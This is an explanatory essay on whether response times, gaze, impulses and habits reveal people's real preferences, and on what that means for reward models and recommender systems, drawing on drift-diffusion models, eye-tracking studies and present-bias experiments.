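In the drift-diffusion model, a fast choice indicates a strong preference. Psychologists who use dual-process theories would suspect an impulse instead. These theories divide thinking into two kinds, which *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) describes as Type 1, which a stimulus triggers automatically, and Type 2, which is deliberate and can override Type 1. If Type 1 thinking is faster, people may make their fastest choices without deliberating.

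Some researchers have used this reasoning to ask whether people are naturally fair or selfish, by checking which decisions are quicker. In *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on a paper of the same name, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) object that a fast decision is not necessarily intuitive, even if intuitive decisions are fast.

The drift-diffusion model offers another explanation for the speed. Suppose an experimenter lets people give up £1 so that a stranger gets £20. Most people find this an easy decision and give quickly, while those who keep the pound tend to be closer to indifference and so decide more slowly. If people must give up £9 for the stranger to get £10, keeping the money becomes the easy decision, and the pattern can reverse. The speeds would depend on the amounts the experimenter picked.

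Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, tested this explanation with data from two choice experiments. Once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option, neither type of choice was systematically faster. They could also make the original speed difference appear or disappear, as they had predicted, by varying the design of a well-known experiment. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of the field, accepts the criticism and advises against firm conclusions about speed and social preferences. It adds that the faster of two responses may still be slow enough to allow deliberation.

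Dual-process theories have better support from puzzles that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. According to the editorial *Personality and Cognition in Economic Decision Making*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that response times on such puzzles fit the theories' predictions, though the evidence from other decision biases was mixed. Dual-process theories are also compatible with evidence-accumulation models. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* describes models in which evidence accumulates as usual, but one threshold sets when a person starts to deliberate and another sets when they decide.

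Krajbich and colleagues argue convincingly that speed alone doesn't show a choice was impulsive. But a fast choice still may not reveal a preference the person would stand by. The model's drift covers everything that pushes someone towards an option while they are choosing, including temptation. A person who grabs a slice of cake may have a strong preference, in the model's sense, and also be acting on an impulse they regret an hour later.

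### Taste before health

Food experiments cast doubt on another assumption of the basic model, that the drift stays constant during a choice. Sullivan and colleagues (2015) tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between foods and found that taste began to affect the choice earlier than health did. They also found that the size of this gap explained some of the differences in people's self-control.

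A later mouse-tracking experiment, *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference*, found the same order. Taste began to influence the cursor's path after about 0.90 seconds and health after about 1.04, and the average choice took 1.63 seconds. People picked the healthier food in only about a third of the choices that tested their self-control, and they took 0.14 seconds longer when they did. *Relationships Among Dietary Cognitive Restraint, Food Preferences, and Reaction Times* describes an earlier study of women concerned about their weight, who were also slower when they chose a healthy food over a tastier one.

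In drift-diffusion terms, the evidence starts moving towards the cake on taste alone. If it reaches the barrier before health has any effect, the person picks the cake. Otherwise, health starts to push the evidence the other way, and it has to move back past zero before the person picks the salad. A healthy choice therefore tends to be slow even for someone who cares a lot about health.

Suppose a dieter chooses between cake and salad ten times. She picks salad six times, taking 1.4 seconds each time, and cake four times, taking 0.8 seconds. What a reward model learns from this depends on how it uses the times:

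- From the choices alone, it puts salad ahead, with a score gap of 0.41.
- If it divides her mean choice by her mean time, as Li, Zhang and colleagues do, salad still leads, by 0.17. Only the averages matter, so it makes no difference which choices were quick.
- If it divides each choice by its own time, each cake counts for 1.25 and each salad for 0.71. The totals are 5.0 for cake and 4.3 for salad, so cake is now ahead.

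Sun and colleagues' method works in the last of these ways when only one person has answered each question. ResponseRank would also put cake ahead if it sorted all ten choices together. It uses only the order of the times, so the difference could be tiny as long as every cake choice was faster than every salad choice.

An assistant that used those scores to order her lunches would order cake. She resisted cake more often than not, but the assistant would treat the effort of resisting as a sign that she hardly cared.

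The effect is probably smaller than in the example. If choosing cake took 1.50 seconds and choosing salad took 1.64, matching the 0.14-second difference in the mouse-tracking experiment, dividing each choice by its time would cut salad's lead by only about a fifth. But the error would still favour the tastier food, however many choices the system collected.

With a constant drift, the model predicts that she will take equally long on average whether she chooses cake or salad. A consistent difference between the two times is evidence that the simple model doesn't fit her, but it doesn't identify the reason. Taste may have had a head start, or she may have been much hungrier on some days than on others.

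A designer also couldn't fix the problem by discounting all fast choices. A committed vegetarian turns down a steak at once and would stand by that decision. *Relationships Among Dietary Cognitive Restraint, Food Preferences, and Reaction Times* describes another study, in which people with more self-control resolved conflicts between healthy and unhealthy foods faster. Slow choices can go wrong too, for example when someone spends a minute persuading themselves that they have earned the cake.

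### Hesitating over a recommendation

A choice between two foods has a definite question and a definite answer, but a person who hesitates over a recommended video may never give an answer. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, define hesitation as uncertainty and extra mental effort before someone decides whether a recommendation interests them. Hesitation is sometimes followed by what they call "tolerance", in which a person starts watching or reading something out of curiosity and carries on after realising that they don't want it.

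The researchers ran two surveys through CSDN, a Chinese community for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation. 64% said hesitation often arose when they had too little information to judge or doubted its quality, and 67% questioned whether information was genuine when they saw it was an advertisement. These causes had little to do with how evenly matched the options were. In the second survey, 59% reported frustration or a feeling of wasted time after exploring something and finding it uninteresting, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening.

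Respondents partly agreed with the drift-diffusion view of speed. When asked about a product they already knew well, 60% said that ordering it without much hesitation showed greater interest. But the respondents were developers, who aren't typical users, and some questions were leading. For example, 90% said yes when asked whether clicking on a product without buying it or adding it to the cart implied that "you are not truly interested". People are also poor at predicting whether they will quit an app.

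Zou and colleagues therefore looked for tolerance in activity logs. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks that didn't lead people to buy the item, save it or add it to the cart. On Kuaishou, they compared how much of each video a person watched with that person's average. On both, people who showed more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active in the next.

The Taobao result is weak evidence that tolerance drives people away. Someone who clicks unusually often one week will usually click less the next, whatever they thought of the products. Activity was also measured in clicks, so the heaviest clickers would tend to score high on tolerance and then show a decline in activity. The Kuaishou measure avoids this particular problem because it uses the share of each video watched.

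The field test is more informative. It ran on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users. The platform's ranking model had counted every click as a sign of interest. Zou and colleagues changed the model so that a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. In two test groups, the model treated clicks followed by shorter viewing as a lack of interest. In two others, it treated them as weak interest and gave them less weight the further the viewing fell below the person's usual share. Each group had 80,000 users, and each test lasted seven days.

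| How the system treated shorter viewings | Test group | Change in next-day return | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a lack of interest | 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| As a lack of interest | 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| As weak interest | 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| As weak interest | 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The changes are small, and the daily results for next-day return ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. Still, returns rose on 21 of the 28 days and on average in all four groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In three groups, people spent less time on the platform and came back slightly more often. Zou and colleagues suggest that people hadn't valued the lost minutes. The result is consistent with this, but the team did not ask users whether they were more satisfied, and people also return to apps out of habit.

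The test also did not measure tolerance as the researchers define it. Someone who gives up on a video early has largely stopped tolerating it, but someone who endures a dull video to the end counts as fully interested. The change made the system rely more on viewing time, much as a "valid read" does for articles.

The test also left out the pause before a click. For future work, Zou and colleagues propose measuring a "hesitation tax", the extra time a person spends before concluding that an item doesn't interest them. A system would have to treat the six seconds on the jacket as a penalty, whereas a ranking based on dwell time adds them to the jacket's score. The system would first need to know that the person wasn't interested, and scrolling on doesn't always mean that, because she may have liked the jacket and decided to wait until payday.

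## Gaze: what looking at something shows

The system that timed the woman's six seconds on the jacket had no record of what she looked at. If her eyes went back and forth between the price and the size chart, she was probably thinking of buying it, but if they rested on the model's shoes, she may not have cared about the jacket at all. Gaze data can make a pause much easier to interpret. But looking at an option also seems to make people more likely to choose it, which makes gaze harder to use as evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

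### From eye positions to looking time

An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates many times a second where on the screen they are pointed. When they stay pointed at roughly the same place for about a tenth of a second or longer, the software counts a fixation. If a tracker takes 50 readings a second and 15 in a row fall on nearly the same spot, the fixation lasted 0.3 seconds. Between fixations the eyes make fast jumps, called saccades, during which people take in almost no visual information. The software assigns each fixation to a region, such as a picture or a word, and adds up the durations of the fixations in each region to get its total looking time.

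Matching fixations to regions is harder with text than with pictures, because the recorded position tends to drift up or down the page and a fixation can land on the wrong line. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded 24 people reading pairs of chatbot answers. If a fixation seemed to jump to another line but further to the right, they moved it back to the line the person had been reading. This is usually correct, because readers jump left when they start a new line, but it misplaces the gaze of someone who glances up to reread the end of a sentence.

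Webcams are cheaper than laboratory trackers and less accurate. Chang and colleagues used webcam gaze and mouse data in their reward models. They began with 83 workers and removed 24 after checking the recordings and the workers' written summaries.

Even a perfect eye tracker would record only where the eyes point. People can stare at a paragraph while thinking about something else, and they also take in words slightly to the right of the one they are looking at.

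### The attentional drift-diffusion model

In the basic diffusion model, evidence for two options accumulates until it reaches a barrier, and it doesn't matter where the person looks. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, added one assumption, which is that people partly discount the option they are not looking at. In their version, the running total V changes every millisecond. While the person looks at the left option,

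V<sub>t</sub> = V<sub>t−1</sub> + d(r<sub>left</sub> − θ r<sub>right</sub>) + ε<sub>t</sub>

and while they look at the right one,

V<sub>t</sub> = V<sub>t−1</sub> − d(r<sub>right</sub> − θ r<sub>left</sub>) + ε<sub>t</sub>

Here r is how much the person likes each option, d sets the speed and ε is random noise. The person picks left if V reaches +1 and right if it reaches −1. The factor θ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, where the person looks makes no difference and the model reduces to the basic one. At 0, the person ignores whichever option they are not looking at.

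To estimate θ, the researchers had 39 hungry students rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then make 100 choices between pairs, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 50 times a second. Afterwards each student ate the snack they had picked in one randomly selected choice. The best fit for the group was θ = 0.3, with d = 0.0002 per millisecond. When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, the average θ was 0.52, and 35 of the 39 had a value below 1.

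Suppose a student rates crisps 5 and chocolate 6, with crisps on the left. While she looks at the crisps, V rises by 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 6) per millisecond, or 0.64 per second. While she looks at the chocolate, it falls by 0.90 per second. Leaving out the noise, two patterns of looking lead to different choices:

| | First look | Second look | Third look | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer on chocolate | Chocolate, 1 s: V = −0.90 | Crisps, 0.4 s: V = −0.64 | Chocolate, 0.4 s: V = −1 | Chocolate |
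| Longer on crisps | Crisps, 1 s: V = 0.64 | Chocolate, 0.4 s: V = 0.28 | Crisps, 1.1 s: V = 1 | Crisps |

With these ratings, the evidence moves towards the crisps overall whenever she spends more than about 58% of the time looking at them. A system that recorded her gaze and her choice would find that both favoured the crisps. If the model is right, looking at the crisps helped to produce the choice, so the system would be wrong to treat her gaze as independent confirmation.

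The students looked left first in 74% of choices, and those who did so more often chose the left snack more often. They were no more likely to look first at the snack they had rated higher. Later looks lasted about as long whether the student liked the snack or not. In this experiment, a single look was therefore weak evidence of how much a student liked a snack, although total looking time was related to which snack they chose.

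The researchers included only people who regularly ate such snacks and were not on a diet. This made the ratings meaningful but also excluded most people who might have wanted a chocolate bar and wished they didn't.

### Does looking cause choosing?

The model assumes that looking affects choice, but the same data could have other explanations. People might look longer at things they already like, or they might decide first and then look at the chosen snack until they press the button. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel acknowledged that their evidence did not establish causation.

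In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) asked people which of two faces was more attractive. People looked at both faces about equally at first, then gradually looked more at the one they went on to choose. This shift was much weaker when they judged the shape of the faces instead. When the researchers controlled how long people looked at each face, people tended to choose the one they had looked at longer. Showing a face for longer without the eye movements did not have this effect, so familiarity alone is unlikely to explain it.

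Similar experiments with food suggest that looking amplifies how people feel about an item. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* cites evidence that people choose an item more often after looking at it longer, unless they dislike it, in which case they choose it less often. In one test, a computer alternated between two similarly rated snacks, showing one for 0.9 seconds at a time and the other for 0.3. Showing a snack for longer raised its probability of being chosen by about 7 percentage points, though this result could fairly easily have been due to chance. Later tests found an increase of about 10 points for art posters and a fall of 7 points for foods people disliked, such as Spam and baby food.

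Attention can even shift choices that have nothing to do with liking. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) manipulated attention while people made visual judgements, and participants' answers moved in the direction the model predicts. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports brain recordings in which gaze strengthened signals of accumulated value in a region involved in preparing actions.

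But some of the link between gaze and choice probably runs the other way. A 2026 reanalysis, *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested two predictions of the model that earlier work had mostly overlooked. One follows directly from the equations. Switching from the right option to the left changes the drift by

d(1 − θ)(r<sub>left</sub> + r<sub>right</sub>)

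so gaze should matter more when the person likes both options. For snacks rated 5 and 6 the change is 1.54 per second, but for snacks rated 1 and 2 it is only 0.42. The last look before a choice should therefore be a better clue to the choice when both snacks are appealing. In four sets of food-choice data, including the original one, it was no better a clue, and sometimes a worse one.

The model also predicted that people who picked the snack they had rated lower would usually have looked at it for unusually long, as the student did with the crisps. Across several datasets, the extra time people spent looking at the snack they chose was about the same whether or not the choice matched their ratings.

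The reanalysis offers an alternative explanation in which gaze has no effect on the decision. The person decides first, then looks at the chosen snack before pressing the key. This explains why the last look usually lands on the chosen item and why Shimojo and colleagues saw a gradual shift, but it doesn't fully explain why total looking time predicts choice. The reanalysis concludes that gaze probably reflects both the decision and what happens after it. This also fits the experiments that controlled looking time, which show that looking can influence a close choice, but not that it accounts for most of the link between gaze and choice when people look freely.

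### Prompting people at the right moment

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) let people look wherever they liked and changed only when they had to answer. Participants considered questions such as whether murder is sometimes justifiable, each with two possible answers. The computer picked one answer at random as the target and, once a participant had looked at it for long enough, asked them to decide immediately. Participants chose the target more often than the other answer. According to Scientific American's *Blind Justice*, interviews afterwards found that they had not noticed any connection between their gaze and the prompt.

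Newell and Le Pelley (2018) tested the finding again. The timing of the prompt slightly biased some visual judgements, but it did not bias moral ones. They suspected that the original result arose because the researchers had excluded trials in which the participant had not looked at both answers for long enough before time ran out. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* puts the share of excluded trials at 16%.

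Excluding trials in this way can produce a bias even if the prompt changes nobody's mind. Suppose participants already prefer the target in 100 trials and the other answer in another 100. The computer waits for a longer look at the target than at the other answer, so it runs out of time more often when they prefer the other answer. If this removes 6 of the first 100 trials and 26 of the second, or 16% in all, participants choose the target in 94 of the remaining 168 trials, or 56%.

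*Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* describes a successful replication with a changed set of questions, and a diffusion model of how the timing could work, but the effect on moral choices remains disputed. The effect on close choices between snacks or faces has more support, and most choices on a recommendation page are more like choosing a snack than making a moral decision.

*Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* gives the example of a woman who has given up veal on moral grounds. As she reads a menu, her eyes move between the veal and the chicken. The waiter arrives while she is looking at the veal, and she orders it. Two seconds later she might have ordered the chicken. An app that tracked her eyes could take her order at such a moment every time, and would then record her as a customer who likes veal.

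### When a system directs the eyes

An app can, even without an eye tracker, influence where people look by making one picture larger, putting it at the top or animating it. If looking at something partly creates a preference for it, the app can then collect evidence of a preference that its own layout helped to create.

Suppose a grocery app shows two snacks that people rate equally, at 5, but gives one a larger picture, so that people spend 60% of their time looking at it. With the parameters that Krajbich, Armel and Rangel fitted, including their noise estimate, people would choose the snack with the larger picture about two-thirds of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would learn a score gap of about 0.7 between the snacks, even though people like them equally. The app might then use those scores to give the same snack the larger picture again.

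The real gap would probably be smaller. When an experimenter forced people to look at one snack for three-quarters of the time, their choices shifted far less than these fitted values imply. But even a small bias can grow if the app keeps using the results to decide which pictures to enlarge.

The app could check for this by randomly swapping which snack has the large picture. If people's choices followed picture size, the designers could estimate its effect and subtract it. Swapping would not remove the effect of bright packaging, because the packaging moves with the snack. Layout also affected which words seemed to interest readers in Chang and colleagues' data, where they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but on the top middle of the left-hand one.

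### Looking at things that used to pay

People can also look at something because it was rewarding in the past. In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) first paid people small sums for finding red or green circles on a screen, with one colour usually paying more than the other. They then stopped the payments and asked people to find the one shape that differed from the rest, a task in which colour was irrelevant. People took slightly longer when one of the other shapes had the colour that used to pay more, although that shape did not otherwise stand out.

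The delay was a small fraction of a second and was larger in people who scored higher on impulsiveness or lower on a test of working memory. This first experiment measured response times rather than gaze. Anderson and Yantis later tracked eye movements during a similar task and found that people also looked at the formerly rewarded colour.

This matters for the second premise, that wanting an item caused the response. Someone who used to win money on a betting app may glance at its logo years after deleting the app. The glance shows that the logo once came with a reward, but not that the person wants to bet now, let alone that they would endorse betting. Drug cues attract the attention of people with addictions in a similar way.

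First fixations are probably most vulnerable to this effect, because people can look away once they notice where their eyes have gone. A system that used gaze could therefore give first fixations less weight than later, longer looks. But longer looks have all the problems of dwell time, including that people may look longer at something because it alarms them or is hard to understand.

### Predicted gaze in reward models

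Several research teams have tried to improve reward models for chatbots by adding information about gaze. Few collections of chatbot answers include eye tracking, so Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used predicted gaze instead of recording the eye movements of the people whose preferences the reward model learns. Their method, GazeReward, feeds each question and answer to a separate model that predicts how long a reader would look at each word. Other researchers had trained this model on recordings of people reading other texts. A small network converts the predictions into a form that the reward model can combine with the text, and the reward model then trains on pairs of answers as usual.

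Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, a paper from the Korean university KAIST, refined the method. People reading English take in about 3–4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14–15 to the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each word's predicted looking time over its neighbours. A neighbour k places away gets a weight of

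exp(−k² / 2σ²)

compared with 1 for the word itself, and the researchers then scale the weights so that the total looking time stays the same. The reward model learns one value of σ for the left and another for the right. In one set of runs these averaged 0.80 and 3.47. With those values, the next word on the right gets 96% as much weight as the word itself, and the next on the left gets 46%. (Strictly, the method works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

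The two papers used different baselines. These results are for the same base model, Llama 3 8B, with the best version of GazeReward for each dataset. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher, and the figure after ± is the reported spread across training runs.

| Paper | Dataset | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | New method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
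| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, 3 runs | OASST1 | Text only | 65.5% ± 2.1 | 71.5% ± 0.5 |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, 3 runs | HelpSteer2 | Text only | 53.3% ± 0.8 | 62.4% ± 1.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, 6 runs | OASST1 | Predicted gaze, not spread out | 69.2% ± 4.9 | 74.8% ± 1.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, 6 runs | HelpSteer2 | Predicted gaze, not spread out | 59.5% ± 3.7 | 62.6% ± 1.7 |
| Lee and colleagues, 6 runs | UltraFeedback | Predicted gaze, not spread out | 65.7% ± 2.1 | 74.2% ± 0.5 |

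GazeReward's gains over text alone are fairly large, and the two other base models the team tried also improved. But the test sets had only 416 and 364 pairs. With so few, chance differences in which pairs were included can easily shift an accuracy figure by two or three points, and the spread across runs doesn't include this error. The paper's largest gain, from 41% to about 60% on a separate benchmark, started from a baseline that did worse than guessing.

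Lee and colleagues' results can't show what gaze adds, because their baseline already included predicted gaze. The gain on HelpSteer2 was smaller than the baseline's spread. When they distributed looking time equally to the left and right, accuracy on OASST1 was 74.2%, almost as high as with the more human-like version. This suggests smoothing the predictions matters more than copying the shape of human attention.

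Both methods calculate predicted gaze from text that the reward model already has, so the predictions contain no observation of the particular person whose preference the system is trying to learn. If two people read the same pair of answers and prefer different ones, their predicted gaze is identical. The predictions can still help, because the gaze model has learned from human readers which words tend to slow people down, and a reward model with only about 6,000 training pairs may not learn this from those pairs alone.

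Lee and colleagues' largest gain was on UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from ratings by an AI model. Predicted human gaze helped predict those ratings too, so its usefulness is not evidence that the system has detected what a human reader wants.

### Recorded gaze

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues compared recorded gaze, which can differ between two people who read the same answer, with predicted gaze on the same chatbot answers. Their 24 readers looked slightly longer, per word, at the answers that people had rejected. Predicted gaze showed a smaller difference, which disappeared when the team included only answers on which all the readers agreed. The difference in recorded gaze remained. However, the labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original dataset, not from the 24 readers. The result therefore shows that readers slow down on answers that other people had rejected,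 but it is weaker evidence of how each reader's gaze relates to that reader's own preference.

Chang and colleagues did compare gaze with each worker's own choice, and found a seemingly opposite pattern. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Both findings can be true. If someone reads a good 80-word answer at 0.25 seconds a word and a confusing 50-word answer at 0.30, they spend 20 seconds on the good one and only 15 on the confusing one, despite reading the confusing one more slowly. A designer who assumed that longer looks always mean stronger preference could therefore pick the wrong answer as the preferred one by measuring time per word.

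Adding webcam gaze to the mouse data made Chang and colleagues' predictions of workers' choices slightly more accurate. But when they used the predictions to train language models, the models' answers improved by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.35 without gaze. The team suspects that the reward model had learned some of the noise in the gaze data. Gaze was most useful for short answers, which people could read without moving the mouse to scroll.

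Chang and colleagues' best accuracy was 64% and Lee and colleagues' was 75%, but the tasks were very different. Lee and colleagues' OASST1 pairs set each question's highest-rated answer against its lowest-rated one, while Chang and colleagues' workers compared answers from strong chatbots on unfamiliar topics, where predictions from text alone were barely better than guessing. Chang and colleagues' reward model also needs recorded gaze, so it can't score a new answer until somebody has read it, whereas gaze can be predicted for any text immediately.

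Headsets could make recorded gaze much more common, because many already track the eyes so that people can select things by looking at them. Apple's Vision Pro highlights whatever the wearer looks at but doesn't share this with the app, which receives only what the wearer selects by tapping their fingers together. On Meta's Quest Pro, an app can receive an estimate of where the wearer is looking if the wearer gives permission, although Meta keeps the camera images on the headset. The app could then log that someone glanced at a betting logo and moved on, and count the glance as interest, which an app on the Vision Pro couldn't do.

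## Impulse and habit: acting against one's own plan

People often do things they had planned not to do, commonly on impulse or out of habit. A system that learns from behaviour has data only on what they did. For example, a headset can record someone's glance at a betting logo, but not their earlier decision to stop betting.

An impulse is an urge that a person acts on at once, against what they had planned or later wish. A man who has to get up early plans to go to bed at eleven, but sees that a new episode of a thriller is out and watches until midnight. A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers, largely regardless of whether the person currently wants the result. The same man unlocks his phone to check the weather and spends a minute on Instagram before he remembers why he picked it up.

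He did want to see the thriller, so the only premise in doubt is the third, that he would endorse the want on reflection. He may not have wanted anything on Instagram, which puts the second premise in doubt too. Moving the Instagram icon to another screen might break the habit, but moving the thriller's icon would probably do little to curb the impulse.

### How a plan flips

Economists often explain impulses with a model called present bias, or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It gives a series of benefits, u<sub>0</sub> now, u<sub>1</sub> one period later and so on, a present value of

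U = u<sub>0</sub> + β(δu<sub>1</sub> + δ²u<sub>2</sub> + δ³u<sub>3</sub> + …)

The parameter δ reduces the value of a benefit a little for each period the person has to wait. β reduces the value of every benefit that isn't immediate by the same proportion, however long the wait. If β is 1, the person has no present bias. If β is 0.5, any later benefit counts for half as much as it would without the bias.

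Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with two films. *Four Weddings and a Funeral* gives a benefit of 7 while the person watches it. *Schindler's List* gives 4 at the time and another 4 later. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, the values are:

| | To watch tonight | To watch next week |
|---|---|---|
| *Four Weddings and a Funeral* | 7 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 |
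| *Schindler's List* | 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 | 0.5 × (4 + 4) = 4 |

The person picks *Schindler's List* for next week. When the evening comes, they are choosing for tonight, and they switch to *Four Weddings*.

Ordinary impatience can't produce this switch. If β is 1, δ is 0.9 per week, and the later benefit arrives a week after the film, *Schindler's List* leads by 7.6 to 7 for tonight and by 6.84 to 6.3 for next week. The extra week multiplies both totals by 0.9, so the order stays the same.

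With these benefits, the person reverses the plan whenever β is below 0.75. Laibson and two colleagues estimated a β of 0.70 by fitting a model to household finances, in which people build up retirement savings while also borrowing on credit cards. The standard error was 0.11, so the true value could easily be on either side of 0.75.

### Snacks, films and rental queues

Read and van Leeuwen tested for such flips in *Predicting Hunger* (1998) by offering free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. The options were apples, bananas, Mars bars, Snickers, crisps and coated nuts. A week later the researchers came back, said nothing about the earlier choice and let people take whatever they liked. If anyone asked, the researchers claimed to have no record of what people had ordered.

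They also varied hunger by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. There were 50 people in each of four groups. The last column below follows from the rates at which people switched:

| When ordering | When eating | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Took an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | about 92% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 56% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 44% | about 83% |
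| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% | about 70% |

About seven in ten of the 99 people who had ordered fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about one in twenty of the 101 who had ordered an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Failing to foresee hunger can't fully explain this, because people switched even when they had just eaten lunch on both occasions.

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) reports a similar pattern with films. According to Laibson's summary, people chose from 24 videos, and 66% picked a lowbrow one to watch that night, compared with 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. Part of the difference may come from a taste for variety, since people who choose several things at once tend to mix them, an effect the researchers also predicted and found.

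Whether a lowbrow film is a vice at all is also debatable. In an email published on the blog Crooked Timber (Farrell 2004, *More on Netflix*), Hunt Stilwell recognised his own rental habits in the experiment but doubted that the two kinds of film differed much in their long-term drawbacks. An experiment with juice avoids this problem because both options are the same drink. Laibson reports that 60% of very thirsty people preferred juice now to twice as much in five minutes, but only 30% chose the smaller amount when both options were delayed by another 20 minutes.

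The pattern has appeared repeatedly in laboratory choices about things people consume on the spot, but experiments with money are harder to interpret. Laibson notes that people may take the earlier payment because they don't trust the experimenter to make the later one, and that they may not spend a payment on the day they receive it. The same doubts apply to the choices between money today and money later that Echenique and colleagues used to test their response-time method.

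Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for preference reversals in everyday life, using four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that mailed DVDs to its customers. Customers kept an ordered queue of films and could have three at home for as long as they liked. They were choosing for later when they ordered the queue, and for that night when they picked one of the three discs at home.

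Volunteers rated 500 films on how far each was one people should watch or one they would want to watch. The researchers then used features such as genre and age rating to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue. They examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film first in 13.3% of pairs when the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and in 11.3% when it was less of one.

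The effect is in the predicted direction but small. Most of the reversals would presumably have happened anyway, since customers returned 11.3% of pairs in reverse order even when the less worthy film had arrived first. Milkman and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because some customers had already watched the first film before the second arrived. Even so, one customer leaving a documentary unwatched would give a recommender very little evidence about that customer's self-control.

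### When a change of mind is not a mistake

A person who queued a documentary on Sunday may skip it later in the week without any failure of self-control. They may have heard that it is dull, come home too tired for subtitles, or realised that they never much liked documentaries.

New information and passing moods should change people's choices in both directions, though. In Amsterdam, hardly anyone who had ordered crisps wanted an apple instead. Moods are a more plausible explanation for the rental queues. Milkman and colleagues asked 121 people why they had once rented a worthy film before a more tempting one but returned it after the tempting one. About 65% said the tempting film appealed more at the time, but 31% said they were keeping the worthy film until they were in the mood for it.

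The researchers reject this second explanation because the extra time customers held worthy films shrank as they gained experience. If keeping such films in reserve were sensible, they argue, experience shouldn't reduce it. The argument has some force, but new customers may also have been bad at predicting their moods and improved with practice. In that case, they held the films longer because they had planned badly, not because they gave in to impulse on the night.

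An unrealistic plan is harder to rule out, because it would also produce changes in one direction. Ordering fruit for next week requires no sacrifice today. If somebody orders fruit every week and eats chocolate every week without regret, the order may be the mistake. Plans can also reflect a temporary state such as hunger. When the snack was due just after lunch, 44% of people who were hungry while ordering chose something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who weren't, although both groups would be eating it on a full stomach.

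The present-bias model describes two rankings, one made in advance and one made at the moment of choice, but it can't establish which is mistaken. Calling present bias an error assumes that the ranking made in advance is the right one. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman ended their paper by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want. Which ranking should count is a philosophical question that experiments on snack choices can't answer.

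Experiments can still provide evidence that people object to their own behavior. Regret would be one sign, but Read and van Leeuwen did not ask about it, and Quickflix's rental records don't show it. Another sign is that people try to stop themselves in advance.

### Separating habit from temptation on the phone

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. It ran from March to July 2020 and had two treatments, which the researchers assigned at random and independently of each other.

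The bonus treatment paid people to use the six apps less for three weeks. Someone who cut their average daily use by an hour earned $50, or $2.50 for each hour avoided. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began.

The limit treatment offered no money. People in this group could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. The app closed when they reached its limit. Some could extend their time, in most cases after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not.

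The economists' model has a term for habit and a term for temptation. Past use builds up a stock, s, which increases the appeal of further use, x:

s<sub>t+1</sub> = ρ(s<sub>t</sub> + x<sub>t</sub>)

If ρ is 0.5, an extra hour in this period adds half an hour to the stock in the next period and a quarter of an hour in the one after. In advance, the person values their use at u, but in the moment temptation makes them choose as if it were worth u + γx. The larger γ is, the more they exceed their own plan.

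The bonus makes it possible to estimate the habit term, because without habit formation its effect should end when the payments end. While the payments lasted, people offered the bonus used the apps 56 minutes less per day than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes less per day in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less per day in the three weeks after that.

Habit formation in this sense means only that use today increases demand tomorrow. It includes reaching for the phone without thinking, but also getting to know people on a forum and going back to talk to them. The lasting effect of the bonus therefore doesn't show how much of the use was automatic.

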